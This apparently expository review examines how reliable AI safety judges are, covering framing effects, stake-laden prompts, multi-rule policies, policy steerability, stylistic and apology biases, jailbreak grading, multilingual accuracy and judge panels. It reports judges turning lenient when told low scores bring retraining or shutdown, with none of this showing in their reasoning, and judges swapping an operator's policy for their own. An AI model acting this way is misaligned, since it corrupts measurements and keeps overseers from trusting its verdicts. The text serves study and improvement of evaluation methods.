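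One question about prohibited goals asked whether the response provided actionable guidance, and the other asked whether it avoided doing so. These are not exact opposites. A person might answer no to both about a response that gave a vague hint, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable. GPT-5's explanations suggest that others were not. For example, GPT-5 answered yes to both questions about a response describing a video game that glorifies war. Its explanation for the first answer was that the response listed specific design elements, and its explanation for the second was that the description was generic.

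Contradictions change the measured harmful rate only if one kind outnumbers the other. A text with two yeses counts as harmful when the evaluator asks about harm and as harmless when the evaluator asks about harmlessness. A text with two noes does the reverse. So:

rate from asking about harm − rate from asking about harmlessness = share with two yeses − share with two noes

This difference is also twice the amount by which a judge's overall share of yes answers exceeds 50%. Hwang and colleagues report that share as an average over the four tasks. GPT-5 answered yes 48.6% of the time, so it found the property in question, such as toxicity or truth, about 2.8 points less often when asked about it directly than when asked about its opposite. Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward yes and found the property 4.8 points more often. Qwen 2.5 3B mostly answered no and found it 36 points less often.

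Evaluators comparing two judges should frame each question the same way for both. Asking each question in two opposite framings doubles the number of queries, but the contradictions make a useful list of cases for a person to check.

### Telling the judge what is at stake

Telling a judge what an evaluation is for may change its verdict, even though this has no bearing on whether a response is harmful. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models grade 1,520 responses, each under four system prompts. The baseline prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. Of the other three, one added that models with low scores would be retrained, another that they would be shut down permanently, and the third that models with high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

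The responses included good answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers and borderline ones, which a model had written to be subtly harmful or misleading. The effect was largest on the borderline responses. This table gives the share that each judge labelled unsafe, for prompts from two safety benchmarks:

| Judge and source of prompts | No stakes | Retraining | Shutdown | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
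| DeepSeek-R1 32B, HarmBench | 33.1% | 26.0% | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, HarmBench | 38.7% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, WildGuard | 34.9% | 33.3% | 28.4% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, WildGuard | 41.3% | 41.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3, WildGuard | 43.3% | 40.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% |

The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, came when the prompt mentioned deployment. Gupta and colleagues expected that prompt to make judges stricter, since a wrong "safe" verdict could expose millions of people to a harmful model. They suggest that training may have made models avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, regardless of the consequences.

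The drop is less impressive given the WildGuard results, where the same judge became slightly stricter when the prompt mentioned deployment. Qwen did not become more lenient on that benchmark's borderline responses either. Across both benchmarks and all four kinds of response, mentioning stakes lowered the unsafe rate in 46 comparisons, raised it in 16 and left it unchanged in 10. Judges seem to become slightly more lenient overall. Gupta and colleagues report average shifts of about three percentage points, but their detailed results average only 1.6.

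Some of the largest shift may also be random. The judge listed as DeepSeek-R1 is a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate R1. It ran at a temperature of 0.6 and graded each response only once with each prompt, so the shift can't be compared with the variation between repeat runs of the same prompt. The prompts also differ in more than the stakes. All three added the words "important context" and an announcement that the judge was taking part in an evaluation, described in the shutdown prompt as a critical safety audit. A prompt with the announcement but no consequences would have separated the effect of the announcement from that of the stakes.

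Gupta and colleagues report that the judge's written reasoning never mentioned the stakes, and conclude that reading it can't reveal the bias. They searched 4,560 judgments for a list of words and phrases and found no matches. But the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently". It is odd that none of them appeared in thousands of passages about harmful requests, so it is worth checking whether the search covered the reasoning. The result tables also account for only about 3,460 of the judgments.

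*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) tested models outside safety, having them choose between two answers labelled with their supposed sources. Swapping the labels "expert" and "unknown" changed how often the judges chose the first answer by 18 percentage points, and swapping "human" and "unknown" changed it by 7. Judges also favoured answers labelled as recent. Here too, their explanations almost never mentioned any of these labels.

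Earlier scores may also affect a verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) compares judges given no information about an answer's history with judges given its attempt number and previous score, and concludes that the previous scores compromise the judges' independence. When a second judge reviews what the first one flagged, hiding the first verdict would be sensible. An evaluator can also leave out the source of the response and the purpose of the test without any drawback.

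### One rule or 57

Adding rules can change the verdict on an existing rule. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a parent asked a chatbot whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and wanted a plain answer without a lecture about consulting doctors. The chatbot replied that short-term use was generally considered safe, gave a typical dose and said that in the parent's place it would probably try melatonin for a few weeks.

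Claude Haiku 5.5 checked a reply against a single rule, which allows information but forbids regulated advice. It found a violation because the reply gave a dose and a personal recommendation for a child. When it checked the same reply against 57 rules, including that one, it found no violation. It mentioned that the reply didn't suggest asking a paediatrician, but treated this as a minor concern.

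The 57 rules are a simplified version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. Liao and colleagues gave six judges 500 conversations and asked about each rule separately, then about all the rules at once. The judge could answer yes (1), unsure (½) or no (0) to whether the response broke the rules. Since breaking any rule breaks the whole set, they called a judge inconsistent whenever:

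verdict on the whole set ≠ highest verdict on any single rule

The judges were inconsistent on roughly 10% to 30% of conversations when given two rules. When given all 57, they were inconsistent on 40% to 80%, nearly always because they were more lenient with the full set.

Liao and colleagues had no human labels to show which verdict is right, but there are good reasons to distrust the separate checks. Mistakes add up over many rules, as they do over many rubric criteria. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 2% of independent checks, it will wrongly flag 4% of acceptable responses when there are two rules and 68% when there are 57.

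Some increase in inconsistency is therefore unavoidable, even if the judge reads the full set perfectly. Many of the 57 rules also concern style, such as "Be curious" and "Be concise and conversational". A judge asked only whether a reply about melatonin was curious could easily say no, but few people would call the reply a violation for that reason.

Accumulated mistakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because verdicts on individual rules also changed. Liao and colleagues found that, depending on the judge, 65% to 79% of the rules had a significantly different violation rate when the judge saw the full set, and almost all of the shifts were toward leniency. Important rules were affected too, and all six judges were less likely to find a breach of the rule that a model must not pursue objectives of its own. Another test gave the judges each rule's rank and counted missed violations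 only if they involved the 20 highest-ranking rules. Every judge was still inconsistent on at least a fifth of the conversations.

In some cases the lenient verdict is plainly wrong. Liao and colleagues describe a reply that told a distressed user that their family would be better off if they died. The judge Olmo-3-32B found that this broke the rule against encouraging self-harm when it checked that rule alone, but not when it checked all 57. Other cases are arguable. One chatbot told a slightly drunk passenger to take the wheel from a much drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B called this encouragement of illegal behaviour when it had only that rule, and safe advice when it had them all. The full set includes a rule about preventing imminent harm, which gives a judge at least some reason to accept the reply. (Telling both of them to stop driving would have satisfied both rules.)

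Liao and colleagues tried to reduce inconsistency by requiring judges to write a verdict on every rule before the final one. Without this requirement, some judges focused on a single rule and overlooked the others, while Gemma-4-31B usually discussed only the rules it found most suspect. The requirement reduced inconsistency for Olmo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5.6 Luna, but increased it for Muse-Glimmer-30B and Haiku 5.5. The final verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the judges' own lists, but the verdicts in those lists were already more lenient than those from separate checks.

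Training worked better. Liao and colleagues rewarded Gemma when its verdict on the full set of rules agreed with its earlier verdicts on single rules, and inconsistency on new conversations fell from 70.9% to 37.5%. Gemma could have become more consistent by changing its single-rule verdicts instead, but only 3.7% of those changed, compared with 36.4% of its full-set verdicts. The training made Gemma more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. If its single-rule verdicts were too strict, the training made its full-set verdicts too strict as well.

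Clearer rules also helped. One model looked for conversations where different readings of the rules led to different verdicts, and another rewrote the rules to remove the ambiguity. The two best rewrites made Gemma consistent on 17.8% and 21.4% of conversations where it had been inconsistent, and the reverse happened on 4.0%. Both added statements of which rules take priority and when some don't apply. But stating priorities doesn't reliably improve consistency by itself. When Liao and colleagues attached OpenAI's own ranking to the original rules, three judges became more consistent, two became less so and one didn't change significantly.

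An evaluator with a long policy could use a separate call for each of the few rules that allow no exceptions and check the rest together. If each check had the same 2% error rate, five separate checks would wrongly flag about 10% of acceptable responses, which a second review could probably handle.

### Explaining an unfamiliar word

A judge may need facts as well as rules. It can't tell whether a message is harmful if the message depends on slang that appeared after its training ended. Alloula and colleagues tested whether an explanation in the grading prompt helps. They define context-sensitivity as the share of texts on which adding an explanation changes the verdict:

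context-sensitivity = (1/N) × Σ 1{f(xᵢ + cᵢ | s) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}

Here xᵢ is a text, cᵢ is the explanation, s is the policy and N is the number of texts. The term in braces equals 1 if the two verdicts differ and 0 if they match.

They used 194 English requests containing words or events from after July 2024, and 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which needed local knowledge. For the English requests, explanations raised the 13 judges' average F1 score by 0.06, or about 10%. F1 combines two of the measures introduced earlier:

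F1 = 2 × precision × sensitivity / (precision + sensitivity)

The open model GPT-OSS gained 0.09, while Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations than without. Some cheaper models caught up with GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For anyone running an older judge, adding a glossary to the prompt is much easier than retraining. Irrelevant explanations, made by shuffling the real ones between requests, did no noticeable harm.

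In the other four languages, explanations did not consistently help, probably because most of the judges had already learned the local terms. Verdicts changed about twice as often on the English requests, and more often when a request contained rare words. Alloula and colleagues infer that judges use new information mainly where their initial beliefs are weak.

A low flip rate doesn't necessarily mean a judge ignored the explanation. One request asked why people online were saying "learn Chinese". The explanation was that sports fans use the phrase to taunt players who might end up in a Chinese league. No judge changed its verdict, but a question about a taunt may be as safe as one about learning a language. To find out whether explanations work, an evaluator has to check whether the verdicts became more accurate.

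### Changing the definition of harm

Alloula and colleagues measure steerability in the same way, except that the policy changes from s to s′ and the text stays the same:

steerability = (1/N) × Σ 1{f(xᵢ | s′) ≠ f(xᵢ | s)}

The researchers' standard policy covers misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate, and it permits neutral information in most of these categories. They also wrote two alternatives. Policy A labels everything about self-harm safe and everything about sex unsafe. Policy B labels any mention of the five categories unsafe, including a question about where to find help for self-harm.

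On the multilingual requests, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5% on average. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points. Removing the policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than two points. The judges were apparently relying on the idea of safety they had learned in training, which was close to the standard policy. An ordinary test of agreement with human labels would not have revealed this, because a judge that never uses the policy can still score well if the policy matches what it learned in training.

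Most judges could follow an unfamiliar rule when it had nothing to do with their training. When told that only ball sports were unsafe, they labelled a set of texts about sports and other topics with over 95% accuracy, though the guard models Llama Guard and Nemotron did much worse. The judges then applied the same rule to the multilingual requests, which were all safe under it because none mentioned sport. Most judges labelled them all safe, including those that were harmful by any normal standard. Nemotron, the small model Tiny Aya and the Claude models got more than 15% wrong.

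To see whether the word "safe" itself was the problem, Alloula and colleagues replaced the two labels with "1" and "2" and removed every mention of safety from the instructions. On the multilingual requests, the judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies. Accuracy improved less reliably. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing would score 50%:

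| Texts judged | Policy A, safe/unsafe | Policy A, 1/2 | Policy B, safe/unsafe | Policy B, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with replies | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with replies | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| SORRY-Bench replies (different policies) | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

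Neutral labels did better in eight of the ten comparisons, but in one they reduced accuracy from 68.4% to roughly the level of guessing. A higher flip rate is useful only if the right verdicts flip. If a new policy should change 150 of 1,000 verdicts, a judge that changes 50 has a steerability of 5%, whether all 50 changes were correct or only 20 were.

The prompt with neutral labels also had a clearer layout. It set out what belonged in category 1 and category 2 for each topic, while the safety prompt described levels of severity and left the judge to turn them into a verdict, so some of the gain may come from the layout rather than the labels. An evaluator can easily try both.

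Alloula and colleagues' judges changed only 5% of their verdicts, while Weng and colleagues' changed 32% to 71%, perhaps because the two tests differed greatly. Weng and colleagues made one policy stricter or more lenient and used records chosen so that many were borderline. Alloula and colleagues reversed the treatment of whole subjects, so judges had to classify a request encouraging self-harm as safe. Judges may adjust a threshold more readily than they adopt a new definition of harm. Alloula and colleagues also told the judges to answer without explaining and capped their output at 512 tokens, which may have held back models such as gpt-oss-safeguard that are designed to reason from a policy. The judges also differed from one another, with GPT-5.2 consistently among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least.

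### When should a judge resist a policy?

A judge model's resistance to a policy change is a fault when the change is reasonable and the person making it has the right to do so. A news organisation may need to allow descriptions of violence that a children's app would block, and a service in a country where alcohol is illegal may want to flag a question about wine. A judge that keeps applying its own standard will give both the wrong verdict, and the verdict will not show that the judge did not apply their policies.

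In a benchmark, it is nearly always a fault for a judge model to substitute its own policy for the one supplied, because this spoils the measurement. Labelling a response "safe under policy A" can do little harm, since the label doesn't send the response to anyone. Researchers sometimes need to apply a policy they disagree with, for example to find out how many responses a very permissive company would let through.

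On a live filter, this resistance to new rules can protect people. If a mistaken edit removed child sexual exploitation from the list of prohibited content, most people would want the filter to keep blocking it. The new instruction may also come from someone with no authority over the policy, such as a user whose message claims that the rules have changed. Similarly, a judge that accepts a helpful definition of a slang word may also accept a false one. Alloula and colleagues warn that more adaptable judges are more vulnerable to incorrect information.

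Relying on a judge's trained habits for this protection is risky, however, because the owner can't see exactly what content they cover. A judge that refuses to allow child exploitation may also refuse to allow a health charity's sex education. It would be safer to put the few absolute prohibitions in a separate filter that ordinary policy changes can't affect, and use a steerable judge for everything else. If that judge can't apply a policy, it should return an error, so that someone notices the failure before its verdicts are included in a measured rate.

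## Does a judge that works on one kind of text work on another?

A judge's accuracy can change with a response's style, subject and language, and with the chatbot that wrote it, even if the grading prompt stays the same. A good score on one test set therefore may not carry over to another kind of text.

One reason is that a test score is an average over different kinds of text:

overall accuracy = sum over all kinds of (share of texts × accuracy on that kind)

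*Safer or Luckier?* asked 11 judges to choose the safer of two responses and compared their choices with those of trained annotators. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators on 71% of the 2,303 pairs. It agreed on 78% of pairs about child sexual abuse and 69% about toxic language, but only 59% or 60% about self-harm, misinformation and sexually explicit content. Half of the pairs concerned child sexual abuse. If the five subjects had been equally common, the same judge would have agreed with the annotators on 65% of pairs.

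A judge can also score well by using a shortcut that happens to work on the test set. Suppose 80% of the harmless responses in a test contain an apology, because they are refusals, while only 5% of the harmful ones do. A judge that checked only for an apology would catch 95% of the harmful responses and pass 80% of the harmless ones. If a newer chatbot apologised in only 20% of its refusals, the same judge would wrongly flag the other 80%. The original test could not reveal this problem, because a judge that correctly identified harm would give mostly the same verdicts on it.

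### The same content in a different style

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, took 100 responses, half of them harmful, and had a model rewrite each one as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched at least 99% of the time. The judges' verdicts should therefore have stayed the same too. The table gives the miss rate, the share of harmful texts that each judge labelled safe:

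| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News report | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The largest increase, 24 percentage points, means the HarmBench classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful texts, which is probably not due to chance. Even in the least favourable case, where it caught all six texts it had originally missed and missed 18 others, the McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.02. WildGuard's increase of five texts could well be due to chance.

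The HarmBench classifier also flagged fewer harmless texts when they were written as stories (14%, compared with 22% otherwise), so it seems to be more lenient toward stories in general. Llama Guard 3 was slightly stricter with stories, so evaluators can't assume that every judge will miss more harmful text when it is written as a story.

The human labels confirm that the rewrites were still harmful, but not that they were as harmful as the originals. A story may be vaguer than the instructions it came from, which would make it more borderline and a "safe" verdict more understandable. Eiras and colleagues also tested only four judges, all from 2024 or earlier.

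### Apologetic wording

The most striking number in *Safer or Luckier?* comes from pairs of nearly identical responses, which differed only in that one contained apologetic wording. The correct answer was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic version safer, giving it a net preference of up to 98%. (The net preference is the share of choices for the apologetic version minus the share for the original.)

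This shows that the preference is consistent, but it could still be weak, because even a slight preference for apologies can decide every comparison between otherwise identical responses. A more realistic test compared responses from two different chatbots and added the apologetic wording to only one chatbot's responses. The added wording changed how often a judge preferred that chatbot by at most 15 percentage points. The change was more than two points for nine of the 11 judges, including Command R, which preferred the apologetic chatbot eight points less often.

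Swapping the order of the two responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points, while making responses wordier had little effect. An evaluator can control for order by showing the judge each pair in both orders. A judge that grades one response at a time doesn't have this problem.

Random variation can't explain these shifts. When the researchers reran the judges at temperature zero, up to 5.7% of individual choices changed, but the chatbots' overall scores moved by no more than 0.6 points.

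Judges that agreed more often with people weren't always less affected by apologetic wording. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. Command R Plus had the lowest agreement, but apologetic wording shifted its results by only one point. GPT-4o agreed with people 68% of the time, and its results shifted by 13 points. The agreement figures are probably somewhat too low, because judges and annotators had different instructions. When two responses were equally safe, judges had to answer "tie", whereas annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one.

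All of these judges are now old. In a comparison that included newer ones, Zhou and colleagues found that text that leaves the harmful content intact can still mislead some judges. They also found that the effect varies greatly by judge and that a rubric focused on content can sharply reduce it.

Larger judges aren't reliably more stable. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that smaller guard models' scores varied more between paraphrases of the same response, but *Safer or Luckier?* found that size made no consistent difference to how judges reacted to surface features.

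### Are judges no better than a coin flip?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges do little better than chance on responses to adversarial prompts, which are prompts designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. The researchers put 100 HarmBench requests to four chatbots, both directly and with four automated attack methods. A first judge scored every response. People then labelled 6,642 responses that this judge had flagged, and found 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless. (The paper gives the shares as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, which appear to be the wrong way round.)

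Four other judges graded 2,746 of these responses, half of them harmful, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives two different figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%.

A different threshold would not have rescued them. The researchers checked this with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC, which measures how well a judge's scores separate harmful texts from harmless ones at every possible threshold. If we pick one harmful and one harmless text at random:

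AUROC = P(the harmful text scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

An AUROC of 1 means every harmful text scores above every harmless one, while random scores would give 0.5. For JailJudge, one of the four judges, AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B's responses ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers prompted Llama.

These results come from an unusually hard set of responses, so they don't show that judges are close to guessing in general. Most adversarial prompts fail because the chatbot refuses or writes something irrelevant. Such responses are easy to grade, but the first judge had already filtered most of them out. It had wrongly labeled every harmless response left in the set as harmful, so another judge was more likely than usual to make the same mistake.

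Suppose chatbots write 10,000 responses and the first judge flags 1,000 of them, of which 220 are harmful, about the same proportion as in the study. A second judge flags 80% of those 220. Because its weaknesses are similar to the first judge's, it also flags 70% of the 780 harmless ones. The other 9,000 responses are all harmless, and the second judge passes them.

| Responses used to test the second judge | Accuracy |
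|---|---|
| Balanced sample of flagged responses | 55% |
| All 1,000 flagged responses | 41% |
| All 10,000 responses | 94% |

The filtering makes this judge look bad. Balancing the sample makes it look better, because most of the flagged responses are harmless and the judge is worse at classifying those.

A judge with 94% accuracy can still greatly overstate how often attacks succeed. The second judge flags 722 responses, only 176 of them harmful, so it reports a harmful rate of 7.2% when the true rate is 2.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* rightly warns that a judge's mistakes can make an attack seem more effective than it is. The danger is greatest when an evaluator allows many attempts at each request and counts a single flag as success. If a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that it will flag at least one of 1,000 harmless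 responses. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses to a request before concluding that the chatbot has given harmful help.

The study provides very little evidence about harm that judges miss, because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge did not flag. If 90 of the 9,000 unflagged responses in the example were harmful, the first judge would have caught only 220 of 310 harmful responses, or 71%, but the flagged responses would look the same. The four judges' miss rates also apply only to harmful responses that another judge had caught, which may be easier to catch than the rest.

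The judges and people may also disagree partly because they applied different policies. The human labellers counted a response as harmful if it partly complied, even if it included significant caveats or its instructions wouldn't work, while the judges came with their own definitions of harm. The human labels seem fairly reliable, since the researchers checked 90 of the outside labellers' verdicts and agreed with 95% of them.

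### Who wrote the response

In the same study, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. Chance may explain much of the gap, because the balanced set averaged only 137 responses per combination of chatbot and prompting method, and the researchers picked out this pair from many.

In *MHSafeEval*, the mental-health test, agreement between two judges also depended on which chatbot wrote the responses. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite graded the same responses from eight chatbots. Their verdicts matched on 62% of Gemini 2.5's responses but only 41% of Llama 3.1's, so an estimate based only on Gemini's responses would overestimate agreement on Llama's.

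*MHSafeEval* found no sign that judges favour chatbots from their own model family, because its two judges agreed about equally often on responses from GPT-3.5 (60%) and Gemini 2.5. But agreement is a poor test for favouritism. A judge that was lenient towards chatbots from its own family would probably disagree more often with a judge from outside it, and the agreement rate doesn't show which judge was more lenient.

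A better test compares the rates that different judges give the same chatbot. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, did this and found no strong pattern of favouritism, but *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) did find a difference. A Gemini judge rated 26% of Gemini 3 Pro's responses safe, compared with 18% for a GPT-4o judge, while both rated 40% of Claude Opus 4.5's responses safe. The comparison used 150 responses in all. The percentages are consistent with 50 per chatbot, which would make the Gemini difference four responses.

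Judges' favouritism toward their own model family therefore looks weak or inconsistent on present evidence. An evaluator can still easily avoid any such bias by choosing a judge from a family that isn't being tested.

### New prompts and new subjects

Guard models can do much worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared several on 1,300 public prompts and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%, while Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

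Qwen3Guard may have done better on the public prompts because its training data included them or very similar ones. The new prompts may also have been harder, or included a larger share of the kinds that Qwen3Guard handles badly. Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why one model lost 57 points and another fewer than seven, but the comparison can't separate these causes. Whatever the cause, anyone whose traffic resembled the new prompts would have made a mistake by choosing the guard model with the best public score.

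A classifier can sometimes handle topics missing from its training data. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small prompt classifier trained on WildGuard's data after every example of four randomly chosen risk topics, out of 16, was removed. On three of the four, it did about as well as a version trained on the full data. Those three probably had enough in common with the 12 remaining topics for the classifier to recognise a kind of harm it had never seen.

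Adding training data can also make a judge worse at its main job. *SEA-Guard* (2026) presents guard models for content that depends on knowledge of Southeast Asian cultures, trained without any general safety data. The largest still classified prompts on general safety benchmarks better than Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B. In preliminary experiments, adding general data improved scores on those benchmarks but made the models worse on culturally specific content, a loss that general benchmarks alone would not have shown.

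### Other languages

The evidence on whether judges work across languages is mixed, but some of it is reassuring. In *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), GPT-5's verdicts matched human verdicts an average of 93.4% of the time across ten languages, and Qwen-Guard's matched 92.6% of the time. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) reports strong agreement between its judge and human annotators on whether responses were safe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi.

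When Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated responses about violence and similar harms, the six judges agreed less with one another. Krippendorff's alpha for their safety verdicts fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu, although about 90% of the verdicts still matched.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, had GPT-4o grade responses in seven languages on a five-point scale. In English, Chinese and Hindi, one native speaker per language also graded 400 responses. GPT-4o gave the same grade as the native speaker for 85% of these responses in English, 81% in Chinese and 78% in Hindi. But weighted kappa, a version of kappa that penalizes near misses less, was between 0.72 and 0.75 for all three languages and lowest for English. With only one annotator per language, small differences may reflect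 the annotators rather than the judge.

For languages with less text online, Nawal and colleagues had no human labels. They translated the responses into English by machine and had GPT-4o grade them again:

| Language | Same verdict | Harmful in original | Harmful in translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 72.4% | 46.6% | 57.1% |
| Lao | 82.7% | 49.3% | 58.7% |
| Swahili | 83.1% | 51.4% | 58.8% |
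| Haitian Creole | 94.7% | 48.7% | 51.3% |

GPT-4o may have overlooked some harm in Igbo, but the translations may also have changed the texts. When a second program translated a smaller set of Igbo responses, the two English versions got the same verdict only 72.6% of the time. Switching translations therefore caused about as much disagreement as switching from Igbo to English, so this test can't show that GPT-4o is worse at judging Igbo.

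Many of the flipped verdicts came from grades near the threshold for harm. Nawal and colleagues counted grades of 3 and above as harmful. When they raised the threshold to 4, the verdicts on Igbo and Swahili responses matched those on their translations at least 89.9% of the time.

Comparisons between conditions were more reliable than the rates themselves. Requiring four commercial chatbots to answer in the language of a web page instead of English raised the share of responses that GPT-4o graded as harmful from 50.3% to 57.4%. When a newer judge, GPT-5.5, graded the same responses, the increase was from 48.7% to 54.1%.

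A correct "harmless" verdict can still mislead readers if the chatbot is bad at the language. Nawal and colleagues had another model examine harmless answers from four small chatbots that had to reply in Chinese or Hindi. The model classed only 40% as real refusals. In another 51.5%, the chatbot blamed language difficulties, misunderstood the request or gave an answer too vague or garbled to use. A low rate of harmful answers from these chatbots partly reflects poor Chinese or Hindi, and it could rise as their language skills improve.

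Ways of refusing also differ between languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of two chatbots in ten languages by government bodies from eight countries and the European Union. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the chatbots tended to avoid outright refusals. In Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and others, they sometimes gave a warning followed by partial harmful instructions. A judge that looks for a blunt English refusal could misclassify either kind of response. Vij and colleagues concluded that their AI judge was promising as a first check but that people were still needed, especially for subtle harms and mixed signals like these.

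Many evaluations don't check the judge separately in each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one study that relied on its judge's results in English and another that reported a single correlation with experts for two languages combined. A combined figure can hide a large gap, since an average agreement of 90% could mean 98% in one language and 82% in the other.

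### Panels of different models

Running one judge several times and taking a majority vote can't remove its consistent biases, but a panel of different models might, if their biases differ. *Safer or Luckier?* tested such panels using majority votes. The smaller models agreed with human annotators 62% to 69% of the time individually and 70% as a panel. The panel of larger models agreed with them 71% of the time, the same as its best member.

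A third panel had only three members, which the researchers chose partly because they had opposite biases. Changing the order of the responses moved Llama 3 70B's results by 18 points one way and Claude 3 Sonnet's by 16 points the other way. Surface features affected this panel much less than they affected most single judges, although order and apologetic wording still had an effect. The researchers chose the members using the same data they tested the panel on, so it might do less well on other data.

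Panels help less than their size suggests because models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this on a task outside safety, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and the nine judges came from seven model families. Kohli estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

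effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. Under this formula, even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent judges (1/0.391).

On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The panel can still be useful, because an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The nine judges' average accuracy on the first dataset was 67.5%, so the panel did 4.5 points better, on average, than a judge picked at random. In the sentiment and toxicity tests described earlier, averaging three models' ratings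 also brought them closer to people's ratings.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly less overlap among ten judges; the panel was equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Treating the ten votes as independent would understate the variance of their average by a factor of 2.85, so the correct confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the one calculated that way.

Shared mistakes also affect safety judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures agreement among its four judges with a concordance score, where p is the share of judges that call a response harmful:

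concordance = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The score is 1 when all four judges agree, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. On several of the 100 requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels. Their errors also overlapped. One judge was right on 54% of responses overall, but on only 17% of those that the other three all got wrong. The test set consisted of responses that another judge had already flagged, so shared mistakes were probably more common than they would be among ordinary responses.

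A majority can also outvote the one judge that follows the policy. If Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct under the policy to label most of the regulated advice unsafe, a vote among the six judges in that comparison would nearly always have overruled it, making the panel's verdicts worse than Haiku's alone.

It makes sense to have a person review split votes, but that person should also check some unanimous ones. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Reviewing only the split votes would have missed these errors.

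## Can a judge's confidence score be trusted?

People can't check every verdict, so evaluators need to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Most judges' confidence scores are too high to read as probabilities, but they still help people choose which verdicts to check. Evaluators can use human labels to correct much of the overconfidence, though the correction may fail when the judge is used on a different kind of text.

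### Where the scores come from

A judge's confidence score usually comes from the probability of the verdict word, which the evaluator computes from the logits of "safe" and "unsafe" as described earlier. If "unsafe" has a probability of 0.1, the verdict is "safe" and the judge's confidence in it is 0.9. Some commercial services hide the logits. Hu (2026) tested 13 judges in *Safety-Flag* and could not get these probabilities from GPT-5.4-mini.

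An evaluator can also ask the judge to state a number, such as 8 out of 10, or run the judge several times and count how many runs agree. As with majority votes, the runs can agree because the judge misreads the policy the same way each time. For evaluators who run their own model, *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) proposes estimating uncertainty with a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

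Hu compared the three common sources of confidence scores on six general models, using about 1,400 items from seven safety datasets. The probability of the verdict word was the best at separating right verdicts from wrong ones for all six models, while agreement across five runs was generally the worst. The confidence levels the models stated were closer to their real accuracy than the verdict-word probabilities were.

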